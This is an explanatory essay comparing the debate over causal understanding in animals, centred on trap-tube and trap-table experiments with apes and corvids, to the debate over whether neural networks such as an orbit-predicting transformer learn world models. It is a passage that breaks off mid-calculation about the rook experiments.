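# What the dispute over animal causal understanding teaches about AI world models

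## What are the disputes over animal causal understanding and AI world models?

Causal understanding, in the study of animal minds, means representing what makes an outcome happen, such as that a surface holds food up or that one solid object stops another. An animal can do well at many tasks without it by knowing only which cues go with a reward. Comparative psychologists, who study how cognition differs across species, have argued for decades over which animals besides humans, if any, have causal understanding. AI researchers now have much the same argument about whether neural networks have "world models". A world model is an internal representation of the state of some domain that the system uses. In stronger senses of the term, it also represents how that state changes and why. The rival view is that networks learn task-specific heuristics, which are rules that give right answers on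 a familiar task without representing the structure that makes those answers right.

New Caledonian crows, which make hooked tools in the wild, have been tested on the trap-tube problem, in which a bird has to get food out of a horizontal tube without dragging it into a hole. *Folk Physics for Crows?* (Taylor, 2020) recounts that three of six crows learned to do this. Those three went on to solve a problem using a table with a hole in it, which looked nothing like the tube, but they failed on a tube with two holes, only one of which could trap the food. On the AI side, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the paths of planets in unfamiliar solar systems almost perfectly, but gave poor answers when it was trained a little further to output the force of gravity on each planet.

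Nobody doubts that the crow and the network succeed, but each success has more than one possible explanation. A crow that has learned the rule "pull away from the hole" will pull the same way on most trials as a crow that understands that unsupported things fall. Similarly, a network can predict the same position for a planet by continuing a familiar sort of curve or by working out the sun's pull. To distinguish between them, researchers need either a case where the explanations predict different behaviour or a way to examine the mechanism itself.

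### The argument over animals

The oldest explanation of animals' success is associative learning, in which an animal learns links between stimuli, or between actions and their outcomes, by experiencing them together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* describes two common forms. In classical conditioning, dogs that repeatedly hear a bell before food start to salivate at the bell alone. In operant conditioning, an animal repeats an action more often because it has led to a reward. For example, a cat shut in a puzzle box first opens it by accident, then over many trials makes fewer useless movements until it opens the box at once.

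Neither form requires any idea of a cause. In *Causal Knowledge in Corvids, Primates, and Children*, Seed, Hanus and Call (2011) give the example of an animal that searches for food under fruit trees on windy days simply because gusts and fallen fruit tend to occur together. Tebbich, Seed and colleagues point out in *Non tool-using rooks, Corvus frugilegus, solve the trap-tube problem* that an animal could likewise avoid the trap by a learned rule that uses, for instance, the distance of the trap or the food as its cue. Many psychologists treat this kind of account as the null hypothesis, which stands until evidence excludes it. Morgan's canon, the 1894 rule against explaining behaviour by a higher mental faculty when a lower one would do, supports this approach. A common worry about associative accounts, also noted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that someone can construct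 one after the fact for any result.

Daniel Povinelli, of the University of Louisiana, holds a view that readers often mistake for the associative one. His book *Folk Physics for Apes* (2000) reported a long series of experiments on what seven chimpanzees knew about tools. It concluded that chimpanzees reason very well about things they can perceive, but know little or nothing about things that nobody can perceive, such as force and gravity. It suggested that only humans may be able to reason about imperceptible things. In *Can Comparative Psychology Crack its Toughest Nut?* (2020), Povinelli insists that this view is not behaviourism. He holds that a chimpanzee named Candy, who smashes mangoes with a coconut, has goals, lasting memories and even abstract concepts of a sort, because an ape that has learned to crack a pecan has some idea what to do with a walnut.

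Weight gives the clearest example of what Candy may lack. A heavy object takes effort to lift, dents what it lies on, and makes a certain noise when it hits something. An animal can learn each of these relations through its senses and reason with them. *More Rope Tricks Reveal Why More Task Variants Will Never Lead to Strong Inferences* (Povinelli and Henley, 2020) calls this first-order reasoning. Higher-order reasoning treats the effort, the dent and the noise as effects of one thing, weight, which is distinct from all three.

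Povinelli and Henley argue that a mind capable of higher-order reasoning, such as reasoning about weight as such, must also have the underlying perceptual representations, but that a mind can have those representations without higher-order reasoning. They think first-order reasoning, which uses only the perceptual representations, is enough to explain every experimental result so far. If they are right, those results are no evidence of higher-order reasoning, and further variants of the same tasks won't provide any.

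Seed and colleagues object to the two-way division because it classes as perceptual both a rule about a line of a certain colour and a grasp of the fact that food cannot pass through a solid barrier. They prefer three levels, with structural knowledge between perceptual and symbolic knowledge. Perceptual knowledge ties a response to an appearance. Structural knowledge covers properties like solidity and weight. An animal with structural knowledge of a barrier should cope when the barrier changes colour, and should be able to find it by touch in the dark. Symbolic knowledge lets an arbitrary mark stand for something else, and may well be special to humans.

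Part of the case that apes understand causes is that they learn some cues much more readily than others, even when the cues are equally reliable. Hanus and Call gave chimpanzees five opaque bottles, one of which held juice. When the juice bottle was the only heavy one, the chimpanzees quickly learned to open it first. When the bottles all weighed the same and the juice bottle had a different colour, the same animals kept opening them in random order. Colour predicted the juice as reliably as weight had, so a learner that only counted pairings should have learned both cues. Seed and colleagues don't think weight is simply more noticeable to chimpanzees, because in another experiment, where weight and colour were both arbitrary signs of food, apes learned weight no more easily than colour. That is a decent answer, though the two experiments used different procedures.

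The two camps disagree less than the tone of their debate suggests. The 2000 book already accepted that chimpanzees and humans share a sense of objects as solid and bounded. The camps still dispute whether using solidity to solve a problem goes beyond perception, and whether it reflects any deeper understanding. Researchers who credit apes with causal knowledge do not always find evidence for it. Civelek, Call and Seed (2020), in *Inferring Unseen Causes*, dropped a reward down an opaque forked tube into one of two cups, with a sound to show which, and their eleven chimpanzees chose at chance. Taylor's view of the crows is close to Povinelli's. Taylor concludes that they seem to reason about holes, surfaces and contact, with no evidence so far that they reason about gravity or force, but that it is too early to conclude that they can't.

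Researchers still disagree. *Twenty Years after Folk Physics for Apes* (Vonk, 2020), a survey of the field by a former member of Povinelli's laboratory, describes researchers as increasingly willing to credit several species with higher-order cognition. However, the new experiments it introduces mostly support Povinelli's doubts. Vonk also calls the sharp distinction between association and cognition false. On this view, higher processes develop from complex associations, so asking which of the two an animal uses is the wrong question.

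### How a network learns by predicting

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. An input, itself a list of numbers, passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function, and the last layer gives the output. The weights start as random values, and a training program adjusts them. For each of an enormous number of examples, the program compares the network's output with the right answer and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller.

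A transformer, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, processes data as a sequence of tokens, which in a chatbot are words or pieces of words. At each point, a mechanism called attention combines information from the tokens so far, giving some more weight than others, and the network then outputs a probability for every token that might come next. In next-token prediction, the usual form of training, the error at each step is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. The error is zero if *p* was 1 and about 4.6 (using natural logarithms) if *p* was 0.01. This training rewards only good predictions of the next token, so the network learns to represent other things only because they help it predict.

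The orbit transformer learned this way, without any text. Vafa and colleagues simulated planets moving around a sun and recorded each body's horizontal and vertical position, every week in half of the sequences and every six months in the rest. They divided each axis into 7,000 bins, each covering about a seventieth of the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and used the bins as tokens. They trained the 109-million-parameter network on 10 million sequences, or 20 billion tokens. The sequences contained only positions, not the masses and forces that shaped the orbits in the simulator.

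Fine-tuning means taking a trained network and training it further, usually on far fewer examples and often for a new kind of output. The weights start from where the first round left them, so the network can reuse anything helpful that is already there. This is what makes fine-tuning a possible test for a world model. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

*F* = *G m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

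where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. A network that already kept track of masses and distances in order to predict positions would have most of the work done, and a small number of true forces ought to suffice. A network that had merely become good at continuing curves would have to start nearly from scratch. The trap table did a similar job for the crows. It was a transfer test, a new task with the causal structure of the old one and different surface cues.

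### The argument over networks

The most common comparison in this dispute comes from the history of astronomy. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus. This was enough to predict their positions very accurately, but it didn't explain why they move that way. Isaac Newton's laws explained the ellipses and also covered a great deal that Kepler's didn't. Foundation models are large networks that people train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The hope is that training them to predict will also take them from patterns to explanations, because a good way to predict data is to model whatever generates it.

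A world model is a good way for a network to predict its training data, but not the only one. Different functions can give the same outputs on all the training data and different outputs on other data. Sceptics therefore suspect that networks often learn only surface statistics, meaning which tokens tend to follow which, or a patchwork of heuristics that each cover part of the task. Vafa and colleagues interpret their orbit results this way, and they cite two 2024 studies that found "bags of heuristics" inside networks trained on mathematical tasks and on the board game Othello.

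Researchers on the other side also look inside the network, usually with a probe. This is a simple function trained to read a chosen property from the network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Othello is a standard test bed for them too. The network is given only a list of moves, and the researchers test whether a probe can recover the position on the board. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, mention a more striking case, in which Gurnee and Tegmark recovered a map of the world from a language model's internal representations. But as Vafa and colleagues stress, a probe shows only that information is present, and the network may not use it.

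Liu and colleagues have also answered the orbit study directly. They got a transformer to form representations of Newtonian force by changing how it takes in positions, adding noise in training and restricting its attention to the immediate past. So the earlier failure doesn't show that transformers are incapable of forming them. A version that could attend far back along the orbit fitted ellipses instead, and Liu and colleagues call that a world model too, a Keplerian one. Vafa and colleagues, who think a network must get beyond Kepler's geometry, would be unlikely to agree, so part of the dispute is over what counts as a world model.

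### How the two arguments met

AI and the study of animal minds have long influenced each other. Research on animal learning inspired reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a reinforcement learning model now explains a wide range of results on classical conditioning. Povinelli and Henley also use a comparison with computers in their argument about apes. They quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark, made about Alan Turing, that a perfect computing machine need not know what arithmetic is, and argue that an animal can likewise keep track of falling objects without any notion of gravity.

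Philosophers were among the first to connect the recent debates about animals and AI. In 2018, Cameron Buckner used image-recognition networks to explain how humans and animals get from sensory experience to abstract categories. Henry Shevlin and Marta Halina argued in 2019 for care in applying rich psychological terms, such as awareness or theory of mind, to AI.

Much of the newer work is about method. In *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) recommend using the practices of animal research to avoid both overestimating and underestimating AI systems. Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations*, draw five principles for testing language models from the study of animals and try them out on transitive inference (if A outranks B and B outranks C, then A outranks C). Mitchell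 (2025), in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a keynote at a leading machine-learning conference, urges AI researchers to borrow methods from the study of babies and animals, especially designing control experiments that challenge their own favourite hypothesis.

The advice is sensible, but Povinelli's argument raises a problem for it. If no control condition can separate higher-order from first-order reasoning in a chimpanzee, it isn't obvious why one could in a network. AI researchers can read and alter every number in the system, which is an advantage that chimpanzee researchers largely lack, but turning those numbers into an explanation is hard.

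Shevlin and Halina's caution also suggests a limit to the comparison. Some psychological terms carry moral weight, because they imply that a system can do wrong or be wronged. The two disputes are similar on a narrower question, whether a system that succeeds at a task represents the causal or physical structure behind it. Whether a crow represents gravity is a separate question from whether it is conscious. Understanding language is separate too. The orbit transformer has no language, and finding Newton's law inside it would not show whether a chatbot understands what people say to it.

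## What would count as having a causal model or a world model?

Part of the dispute over animals is about what "causal understanding" means. Some crows solved both the trap tube and the table, and Taylor credits them with an abstract category, perhaps of unbroken surfaces, that didn't depend on how the hole looked. Some psychologists would count that as causal understanding and others wouldn't, even if they agreed about everything the crows did. Starzak and Gray (2021), in *Towards ending the animal cognition war*, consider this disagreement over meaning the main reason for the dispute. They suspect that both sides largely agree on which problems rats, chimpanzees and crows can solve.

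### Three standards for animals

Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli set the most demanding standard in a 2007 review. To meet it, an animal must represent a causal mechanism it can't perceive and recognise the same mechanism in situations that look nothing alike. Penn's lecture slides, *why are we so odd* (2011), give gravity, connection and rigidity as examples.

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, made this part of a general theory, the relational reinterpretation hypothesis. It holds that most human thinking resembles that of other animals, but that only humans have a general ability to reason about higher-order relations, or relations between relations. In a typical test, an animal sees a pair of identical shapes and has to choose another identical pair, made of new shapes, over a mismatched pair. Chimpanzees, monkeys and pigeons have passed tests of this kind. Penn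 and colleagues reply that the animals seem to respond to how much variety a display contains, which they could do without reasoning about relations between relations. They predict that no animal will pass a test of analogical reasoning. That prediction could fail, but if any success can be explained by a perceptual measure, it is hard to say what would count as a pass.

Penn and Povinelli also expect a creature with causal understanding to wonder why things happen. In 2001, Povinelli and Dunphy-Lelii gave chimpanzees and preschool children objects whose unobservable properties had changed. The children explored the objects more after the change, but the chimpanzees didn't. In *Do Nonhumans Seek Explanations?*, Völter, Lambert and Huber (2020) discuss this result critically and argue for more research using more varied methods.

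Seed and colleagues set the lower standard of structural knowledge, such as knowing that a barrier is solid or a surface is continuous. An animal with this knowledge should cope with a change of colour. It should also do worse when the familiar cue is still there but could not physically work, for example because the "barrier" is too flimsy or small to stop the food. An animal with a cue-based rule should keep responding to the cue as before.

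They tested a version of this with six chimpanzees and six bonobos. Two strings led to food, but one had a five-centimetre gap in the middle. Five chimpanzees and three bonobos learned to pull the intact string. In another version, a lid hid the middle of both strings, and the experimenters stuck a broken string and an unbroken one on top, directly above the real ones. The apes saw nearly the same picture, and it predicted the food just as reliably, but none of the twelve solved this version in 100 trials. Children aged three and a half behaved similarly. Seven of twelve solved the ordinary task, but none of those who began with the lid solved that version. If apes simply learned whichever visible difference went with reward, they should have solved both versions.

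Penn and Povinelli answer results like this by allowing that some animals find certain cues more salient than others, especially cues that tend to go with function. An ape might therefore attend to a gap in a real string and ignore a gap in a string on a lid. Starzak and Gray point out that this account already covers cases between arbitrary association and full causal understanding. They find the structural account no more explanatory so far, since neither account specifies which species should be sensitive to which properties. That seems fair, although the prediction about physically senseless cues is definite enough to test.

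Starzak and Gray propose putting off the question of understanding and studying causal cognition instead, by which they mean anything an animal can do with causal information. They include two kinds of information. Difference-making information is about whether changing one thing changes another. Geometrical-mechanical information is about how one thing acts on another, through contact, pushing or support. Chimpanzees choosing a tool to reach food seemed to grasp that the tool must touch the food, but not that it must touch it in a way that would bring the food closer. They had some geometrical-mechanical information without the corresponding difference-making information.

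The proposal describes each species along three dimensions. One is *sources*, the ways an animal can learn about a cause. An animal can act and see what follows, watch another animal act, or watch events that no animal produced, such as wind shaking fruit from a tree. New Caledonian crows can infer an object's weight from how it moves in a breeze, but show no ability to imitate other crows.

*Integration* is how well an animal combines causal information of different kinds or from different sources. In one experiment, two-year-old children learned that one event predicted another but didn't use this knowledge to make the later event happen. *Explicitness* is how flexibly an animal can use what it represents. Piping plovers use a lot of information to decide whether an intruder is a predator, but their only response is to feign a broken wing. A more explicit representation of a predator could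 guide a range of actions.

Each species would get a score from zero to one on each dimension, and the distances between species would show how much they differ. Starzak and Gray admit that nobody yet knows how to turn behaviour into such scores. Their provisional method, which averages the parts of each dimension, also hides some large differences. An animal that learns perfectly but only from its own actions would score a third for sources, and so would one that learns only by watching nature. The dimensions are still useful for describing networks. The orbit transformer learned only from observation, since it never acted on a planet. Fine-tuning it to output forces in effect tested explicitness, because the network had to use what it had learned about positions for a new purpose.

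### A definition for networks

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "World Model"?, define the term precisely enough for experiments to test. One of their examples is a robot vacuum cleaner that a neural network controls. The definition uses five letters:

- *W* is the world, here a real living room.
- *X* is the input data, here the images from a camera. An observation function α turns the world into data.
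- *Z* is the internal state, the activations at some point in the middle of the network.
- *Y* is the output, here the commands to the motors.
- *M* is the candidate world model, here the robot's position on a simple floor plan.

The first part of the network, *f*₁, turns an image into activations, and the rest, *f*₂, turns the activations into motor commands. There are then two ways to get from the room to a point on the floor plan. A person can look at the room and mark where the robot is, which is a function φ from *W* to *M*. Alternatively, the camera takes an image, the first part of the network processes it, and a researcher applies a map *g* to the activations. The network contains the world model *M* if both routes give the same answer for every state *w* of the room:

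φ(*w*) = *g*(*f*₁(α(*w*))).

Both φ and *g* have to be simple. Otherwise, a researcher could choose any *g*, call the result *M*, and define φ as whatever the whole chain computes. A complicated *g* could also compute the robot's position by itself from any activations that still contained the information in the image. Researchers usually make *g* a linear probe, which computes each coordinate on the floor plan as a weighted sum of activations.

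It is harder to say what makes φ simple when *W* is the real world. Li and colleagues suggest counting a function as simple if a person can reasonably understand it, but admit this is vague. They also accept approximate matches, because real networks seldom compute anything exactly. A network can therefore satisfy the definition and still rely partly on task-specific heuristics.

Li and colleagues require more than correct behaviour for a world model. A program could perfectly predict the board after any sequence of moves in tic-tac-toe by looking it up in a table of all possible sequences, roughly 550,000 of them. They think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. Other researchers define world models by behaviour, particularly on new tasks.

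In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues show why that choice matters by imagining two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up stored measurements, and the other computes *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* is the time. The formula ignores air resistance, so on a certain test it scores 76% and the table scores 83%. Someone who thinks understanding consists in performance on that test has to prefer the table, while someone who treats performance as evidence of what goes on inside the program can prefer the formula. The formula would also do better on times that aren't in the table, so a better behavioural test could lead both people to prefer it in this case. Povinelli and Henley draw a similar distinction for animals between functional questions about what behaviour achieves and representational questions about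 what produces it.

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, proposes a definition that brings in both the inside of the system and its predictions. A system understands some property of a target if it contains an adequate model of part of the target, the model tracks the property without memorising it, stable principles link the model's terms to the target's, and the system can use the model to derive predictions. To separate memorising from modelling, Freeborn uses description length. A hypothesis *H* compresses data *D* if

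*L*(*H*) + *L*(*D* | *H*) < *L*(*D*),

where *L* is the number of bits needed to write something down. The sum on the left is the cost of stating the hypothesis and then whatever it leaves unexplained. A lookup table saves nothing, because it grows with every entry. Compression isn't enough on its own, though. A network that recognises cows by the grass behind them also compresses its training data.

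Freeborn treats understanding as a matter of degree. Kepler understood orbits to some extent because he could derive positions from an ellipse, and Newton understood them better. By this standard, the version of Liu and colleagues' transformer that fitted ellipses would have some understanding of orbits and would differ from a Newtonian version in degree. Freeborn deliberately leaves causal mechanisms out of the account, so Penn and Povinelli would have no reason to accept it as a standard for causal understanding.

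### Four conditions that rule out trivial cases

A network can satisfy the basic definition for trivial reasons, so Li and colleagues add conditions. These conditions also give exact meanings to some words that researchers use loosely.

A world model is *learned* if no comparably simple map recovers *M* directly from the input. If the vacuum cleaner's input already included its coordinates on the floor plan, finding them in its activations would not show that it had learned them. Inputs often contain this kind of information in less obvious ways. For example, counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear picture of geography, so Li and colleagues call for more work before concluding that language models *learned* the world map that Gurnee and Tegmark found in them. They also cite Floris Takens's theorem that, for a system with *n* dimensions, 2*n* + 1 successive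 measurements of a single quantity are usually enough to reconstruct the full dynamics, up to a smooth distortion.

The orbit transformer raises the same problem. Velocity is roughly the difference between successive positions, and acceleration is roughly the difference between successive velocities, so when the positions are a week apart, a linear map on the input can approximately recover both. For any one planet, the force of gravity is proportional to the acceleration. If a linear probe found force in the network's activations, researchers would still need to show that the same kind of probe did worse on the raw positions. Another check is to replace the first part of the network with a random function. If a simple map can't recover *M* from the random function's output, the trained layers are probably doing some of the computation that makes *M* recoverable.

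A world model is *emergent* if no simple map recovers *M* from the output. If engineers train a network to report the mood of a review, it has to represent mood somewhere, so they learn little from finding that representation. The tic-tac-toe table fails this condition because its output is the board. A representation of force in the orbit transformer could meet the condition before fine-tuning but would fail it afterward, because the researchers fine-tuned the network to output force.

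Neither condition guarantees that the network uses *M*. One part of its activations might contain the floor plan while a separate part drives the motors. Chen and colleagues give a human example, a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who commonly misapplies it. Li and colleagues therefore define a *causal* world model as one that helps to determine the output. In the complete form, *M* determines the whole output, as when the position on the floor plan is enough to determine how the vacuum cleaner moves. In the partial form, *M* determines only some aspect of the output.

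The best illustration of the partial form is a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. They found a single neuron whose activation tracked whether a review was positive or negative. They then intervened on that activation to see whether the network's output changed as they expected. When they fixed the neuron at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they fixed it at one, it wrote positive text. The neuron affected the overall sentiment of the text without determining which character came next.

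Finally, a world model may be *local*, meaning that its equations hold only for some states of the world. A 2021 study found that a language model represented the state of a small, restricted world after reading about a series of actions in it. The study gave no evidence that this representation helped explain the model's responses to other text. Li and colleagues speculate that local models are the most anyone can hope to find in a general-purpose system.

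### States, dynamics and causes

These conditions concern only the current state. The vacuum cleaner's *M* gives its position now, and could satisfy them all without predicting where it would be after a left turn. Li and colleagues leave the effects of actions to future work. A model of dynamics takes the current state, sometimes with an action, and predicts the next state. A model of causes also predicts what would happen if something about the world were different. Kepler's ellipses are a good model of how Mars moves, but unlike Newton's laws, they don't give the path it would take around a sun twice as heavy.

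Published claims about world models cover all three kinds. The board positions in the Othello network and the map in Gurnee and Tegmark's language models are states, and so is the mood of a review. So are the map-like representations that Wijmans and colleagues reported in agents that had learned to navigate from rewards. Claims about dynamics are common in model-based reinforcement learning, where a program plans by predicting how its environment will respond to its actions. Its designers usually build or train the predictive part separately, so nobody has to search for it. The orbit transformer's accurate predictions are also evidence about dynamics. Vafa and colleagues' fine-tuning test and Liu and colleagues' reply concern causes, because both are about force.

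Evidence about the state of a game can easily be mistaken for evidence about its rules. Chen and colleagues write that probes showed the Othello network had recovered both. But a probe that reads off the positions of the discs is evidence about the state, not about the rules, which determine which moves can follow.

The standards used in animal research don't match these kinds exactly. A crow might represent where the food is in relation to the hole, that food pulled over a hole disappears, or that the food falls because nothing holds it up. Penn and Povinelli require something like the last of these, and it must also apply to other falling objects. What Seed and colleagues call structural knowledge is harder to classify, because solidity is a property an object has now, but an animal that knows a barrier is solid can also work out what would happen if the barrier were missing.

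### Do the conditions match the controls used with animals?

The "learned" condition has a counterpart in experiments that rule out perceptible cues. Hanus and Call put two cups on a balance beam, hid food in one, and let the beam tip. Chimpanzees chose the lower cup. In a control condition, the experimenter pushed the beam down by hand, so it moved the same way and ended in the same position, but not because of the food's weight. The chimpanzees no longer chose the lower cup reliably. They can't have been relying on the beam's visible movement alone, just as a network with a learned model isn't just passing on something already plain in its input.

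The match is only partial, because "perceptible" and "simply readable from the input" mean different things. Whether a stick is touching a piece of food isn't a weighted sum of signals from the eye, so a representation of contact could count as learned on Li and colleagues' definition, though Povinelli would still call it perceptual. Conversely, an ape that lifts a bottle can feel its weight fairly directly, so a representation of that weight might fail the condition even if the ape used it cleverly. The condition rules out trivial readouts, but Povinelli wants to rule out much more.

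The "emergent" requirement corresponds, in animal research, to ruling out that rewards taught the answer. A crow that has learned to pull away from a black disc may need to represent only which side the disc is on, and that can be inferred from the side it chooses. To exclude this explanation, animal researchers look for success before rewards could have taught the answer. Seed and colleagues describe an experiment in which Martin-Ordas and Call hid food under one of two cups and slid each cup across its own hole in a platform. A transparent sheet covered one of the holes, so the food could still be under its cup only if it had crossed that hole. Apes chose correctly more often than chance even on the first trial. They failed when sheets covered both holes during the move and the experimenter opened one hole afterwards, even though the final view was the same.

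But some of the right biases may come from natural selection rather than the laboratory's rewards. Infant tamarins with little experience of tools already attend more to a tool's size and shape than to its colour. The formal condition is also easier for animals to meet than for a network whose output is a detailed description of the world. An ape's choice between two cups reveals very little about what is in its head, so almost any rich representation would count as emergent.

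Behavioural experiments have no easy counterpart to the "causal" condition. AI researchers can find a representation first, then change it to see whether the network uses it. Animal researchers start with the behaviour. They know that the ape used something inside it to make its choice, and the difficulty is to say what. If an ape represented weight but never acted on it, no test of its choices would reveal the representation. Brain recordings come closer to a probe. Neuroscientists have found "place cells" in rats, for instance, whose activity depends on where the rat is. To show that a rat uses them, researchers would have to intervene on the cells, which goes beyond a behavioural test.

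Research on animals also describes "local" causal knowledge, but the two fields draw opposite conclusions from it. Great apes in one study readily chose an unbroken string or cloth to pull in food, but performed at chance in six trials with wooden canes. Martin-Ordas and Call suggested in 2008 that apes may have specific causal knowledge without recognising that two tasks work in the same way. Penn quotes this suggestion as support for the view that apes lack what makes human causal reasoning distinctive. For Li and colleagues, however, knowledge confined to one domain can still be a world model.

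## What did the control conditions in the trap-tube experiments rule out?

Since 1994 psychologists have devised at least five control conditions for the trap tube, each changing the task so that an animal with causal understanding should behave differently from one following a cue-based rule (a learned rule tied to something the animal can perceive). Each control ruled out some explanations, but usually fewer than its designers hoped.

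### The upside-down trap

Visalberghi and Limongelli introduced the task in *Lack of comprehension of cause-effect relations in tool-using capuchin monkeys (Cebus apella)*. They tested four capuchins that already knew how to push food out of a plain tube with a stick. The new tube was clear, with a hole in the middle and a small trap beneath it. The food lay to one side of the hole, so a monkey had to insert the stick at the end farther from the food to avoid pushing it into the trap. After 140 trials each, three of the monkeys were still at chance. The fourth, Rb, succeeded on 95% of the last 60 trials.

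Rb may have understood that food falls through holes, but could also have succeeded by following a simple rule. Because the trap was in the middle of the tube, "use the end farther from the food" worked every time, and so did "push the food away from the trap". To tell these explanations apart, Visalberghi and Limongelli turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top, where it had no effect, and the food could leave by either end. A monkey that understood the trap would supposedly stop caring which end it used, while a monkey following a rule would carry on as before, which is what Rb did. Povinelli's laboratory later got the same result with Megan, the only chimpanzee there that had solved the tube. With the trap upside down, Megan still used the end farther from the food on 39 of 40 trials, and the laboratory concluded that she did not understand how the trap worked.

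Another control gave clearer evidence about Rb. The experimenters moved the trap toward one end and placed the food so that the shorter way out led over the hole. Rb now succeeded on only 20% of trials, much worse than guessing. The distance rule predicts this result, because a monkey that nearly always used the end farther from the food would usually push the food into the hole.

Chimpanzees did better with the displaced trap. In *Comprehension of cause-effect relations in a tool-using task by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, Limongelli, Boysen and Visalberghi (1995) reported that two of five chimpanzees solved the original tube. When the trap was moved, one of the two lost the food only on its first attempt, and the other made three errors in 30 trials. Limongelli and colleagues thought this favoured causal understanding. The result counts against a fixed distance rule, but in *Tubes, tables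 and traps*, Martin-Ordas, Call and Colmenares (2008) point out that a chimpanzee could still have been following the rule "push the reward away from the trap". A chimpanzee could also have started with the distance rule and dropped it once it failed, which would explain the early errors.

An animal that stops avoiding the inverted trap still hasn't shown that it understands how the trap works. *Assessing Generalization Within and Between Trap Tasks in the Great Apes* (Martin-Ordas and Call, 2009) notes that turning the tube over changes how the trap looks as well as what it does, so the animal may just be treating it as a new problem. A woodpecker finch in one experiment did stop avoiding the inverted trap, but on its successful trials with the working trap, it had put its stick into both ends several times. This suggests to Martin-Ordas and colleagues that the finch wasn't anticipating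 where the food would go. A bird that watches the food and changes ends when the food nears the hole needs no rule about traps, so it would have no reason to avoid an inverted one.

### What people do with a harmless trap

The inverted-tube test assumes that anyone who knows the trap is harmless will use both ends equally. In 2005 psychologists at the University of Redlands in California tested this assumption on people. Ten undergraduates each got a plastic tube, a wooden dowel and a chocolate to push out, in 15 arrangements with no traps, one trap or two. Whenever there was a way to avoid a working trap, every student took it. When the traps were upside down and the chocolate was nearer one end, as in Megan's tube, the students used the end farther from it on 36 of 40 trials.

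The students made the same choice on 16 of 20 trials with no trap in the tube, so the trap had little to do with it. They preferred to push the chocolate the shorter distance, and when it lay halfway along a tube with upside-down traps, they used each end equally often. Another 24 students, who answered from diagrams, chose the end farther from the chocolate on 88 of 96 trials in which the traps were harmless and the chocolate was nearer one end. In Megan's tube, the shorter way out also led away from the trap, so the same preference may explain her success on 39 of 40 trials.

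A short calculation shows how much this matters. If a chimpanzee that understood the tube chose an end at random each time, the chance of its using the far end on at least 39 of 40 trials would be

41 / 2⁴⁰,

or about one in 27 billion. Suppose instead that it used the far end 90% of the time, as the ten students did. The chance is then

0.9⁴⁰ + 40 × 0.1 × 0.9³⁹,

which is about 8%. The students' figure combines several people's choices, and an individual with a firm habit would be even likelier to repeat it 39 times. Megan's result looked close to impossible for an animal that understood the trap, but only because nobody had checked what such an animal would do.

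The Redlands team also used Povinelli's trap table, on which a chimpanzee chooses between two rakes, each with food in front of it. One side of the table has a hole that the food will fall into. In two control versions, the hole is somewhere the food will never cross, so either rake works. When 19 students saw drawings of these control versions, 15 chose the side without a hole in one and 16 did in the other. Most explained in writing that this made losing the reward less likely, which is a sensible reason based on an understanding of holes.

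Povinelli's chimpanzees, by contrast, showed no significant preference between the rakes in those versions. If indifference to a harmless hole shows understanding, the chimpanzees did better than the undergraduates. But an animal that pays no attention to holes will also be indifferent, and only one of the six chimpanzees had reliably avoided the working hole throughout testing. The Redlands team also had preliminary results from a cat, which avoided the working hole on almost every trial after the first ten and then used both sides equally when the food lay in front of the hole. By the same standard, the cat understood the table better than most of the chimpanzees. The team found this odd and attributed it to a flaw in the standard.

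None of this shows that Megan understood the trap. The comparison is also imperfect, because the students had instructions, including that some problems had more than one solution, and met each arrangement only once. They also avoided the working traps immediately, whereas most chimpanzees in the early experiments never learned to. There may well be a large difference in understanding between the two species, but needless avoidance can't be the evidence for it, because people who plainly understand traps do the same thing.

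### Two traps in one tube

One way to repair the control is to penalize avoiding a harmless trap. Amanda Seed, with Tebbich, Emery and Clayton, did this in *Investigating Physical Cognition in Rooks, Corvus frugilegus* (2006) by putting two traps in the same tube, one on each side of the food. Rooks don't use tools in the wild, so the experimenters put the stick in the tube beforehand and the bird only had to choose which end to pull. Whichever end it pulled, the food would reach a trap.

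The experiment used four tubes. A black disc closed the bottom of the working trap, so food that fell in stayed there. One kind of harmless trap had the disc at the top, which let the food slide across, and the other had no disc, so the food dropped through to the bird.

| Tube | What is in it | Where the food has to go | Rule it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The working trap and the covered trap | Across the covered trap and out of the end | "Pull away from the trap", since there is one on each side |
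| B | The working trap and the bottomless trap | Down through the bottomless trap | "Pull toward the covered trap" |
| C | Both harmless traps, with plugs in the ends of the tube | Down through the bottomless trap | "Pull away from the trap with a disc at the bottom" |
| D | Both harmless traps, with the tube lowered so that the surface beneath blocks the bottomless one | Across the covered trap and out of the end | "Pull toward the bottomless trap" |

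Seven of eight rooks quickly solved the first tube they were given, either A or B, and all seven then succeeded when the experimenters switched them to the other. This ruled out the possibility that they had only learned to pull toward one particular harmless trap. They could still have learned to pull away from the working trap, which looked the same in both tubes. Tubes C and D removed that cue, and six of the seven birds failed to transfer to them. The other bird, a female, solved both.

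With seven birds taking the tests, one of them might have passed by luck. Suppose that a bird that is only guessing has a 5% chance of passing any one tube, the usual threshold in psychology. The chance that at least one of seven guessing birds passes a given tube is

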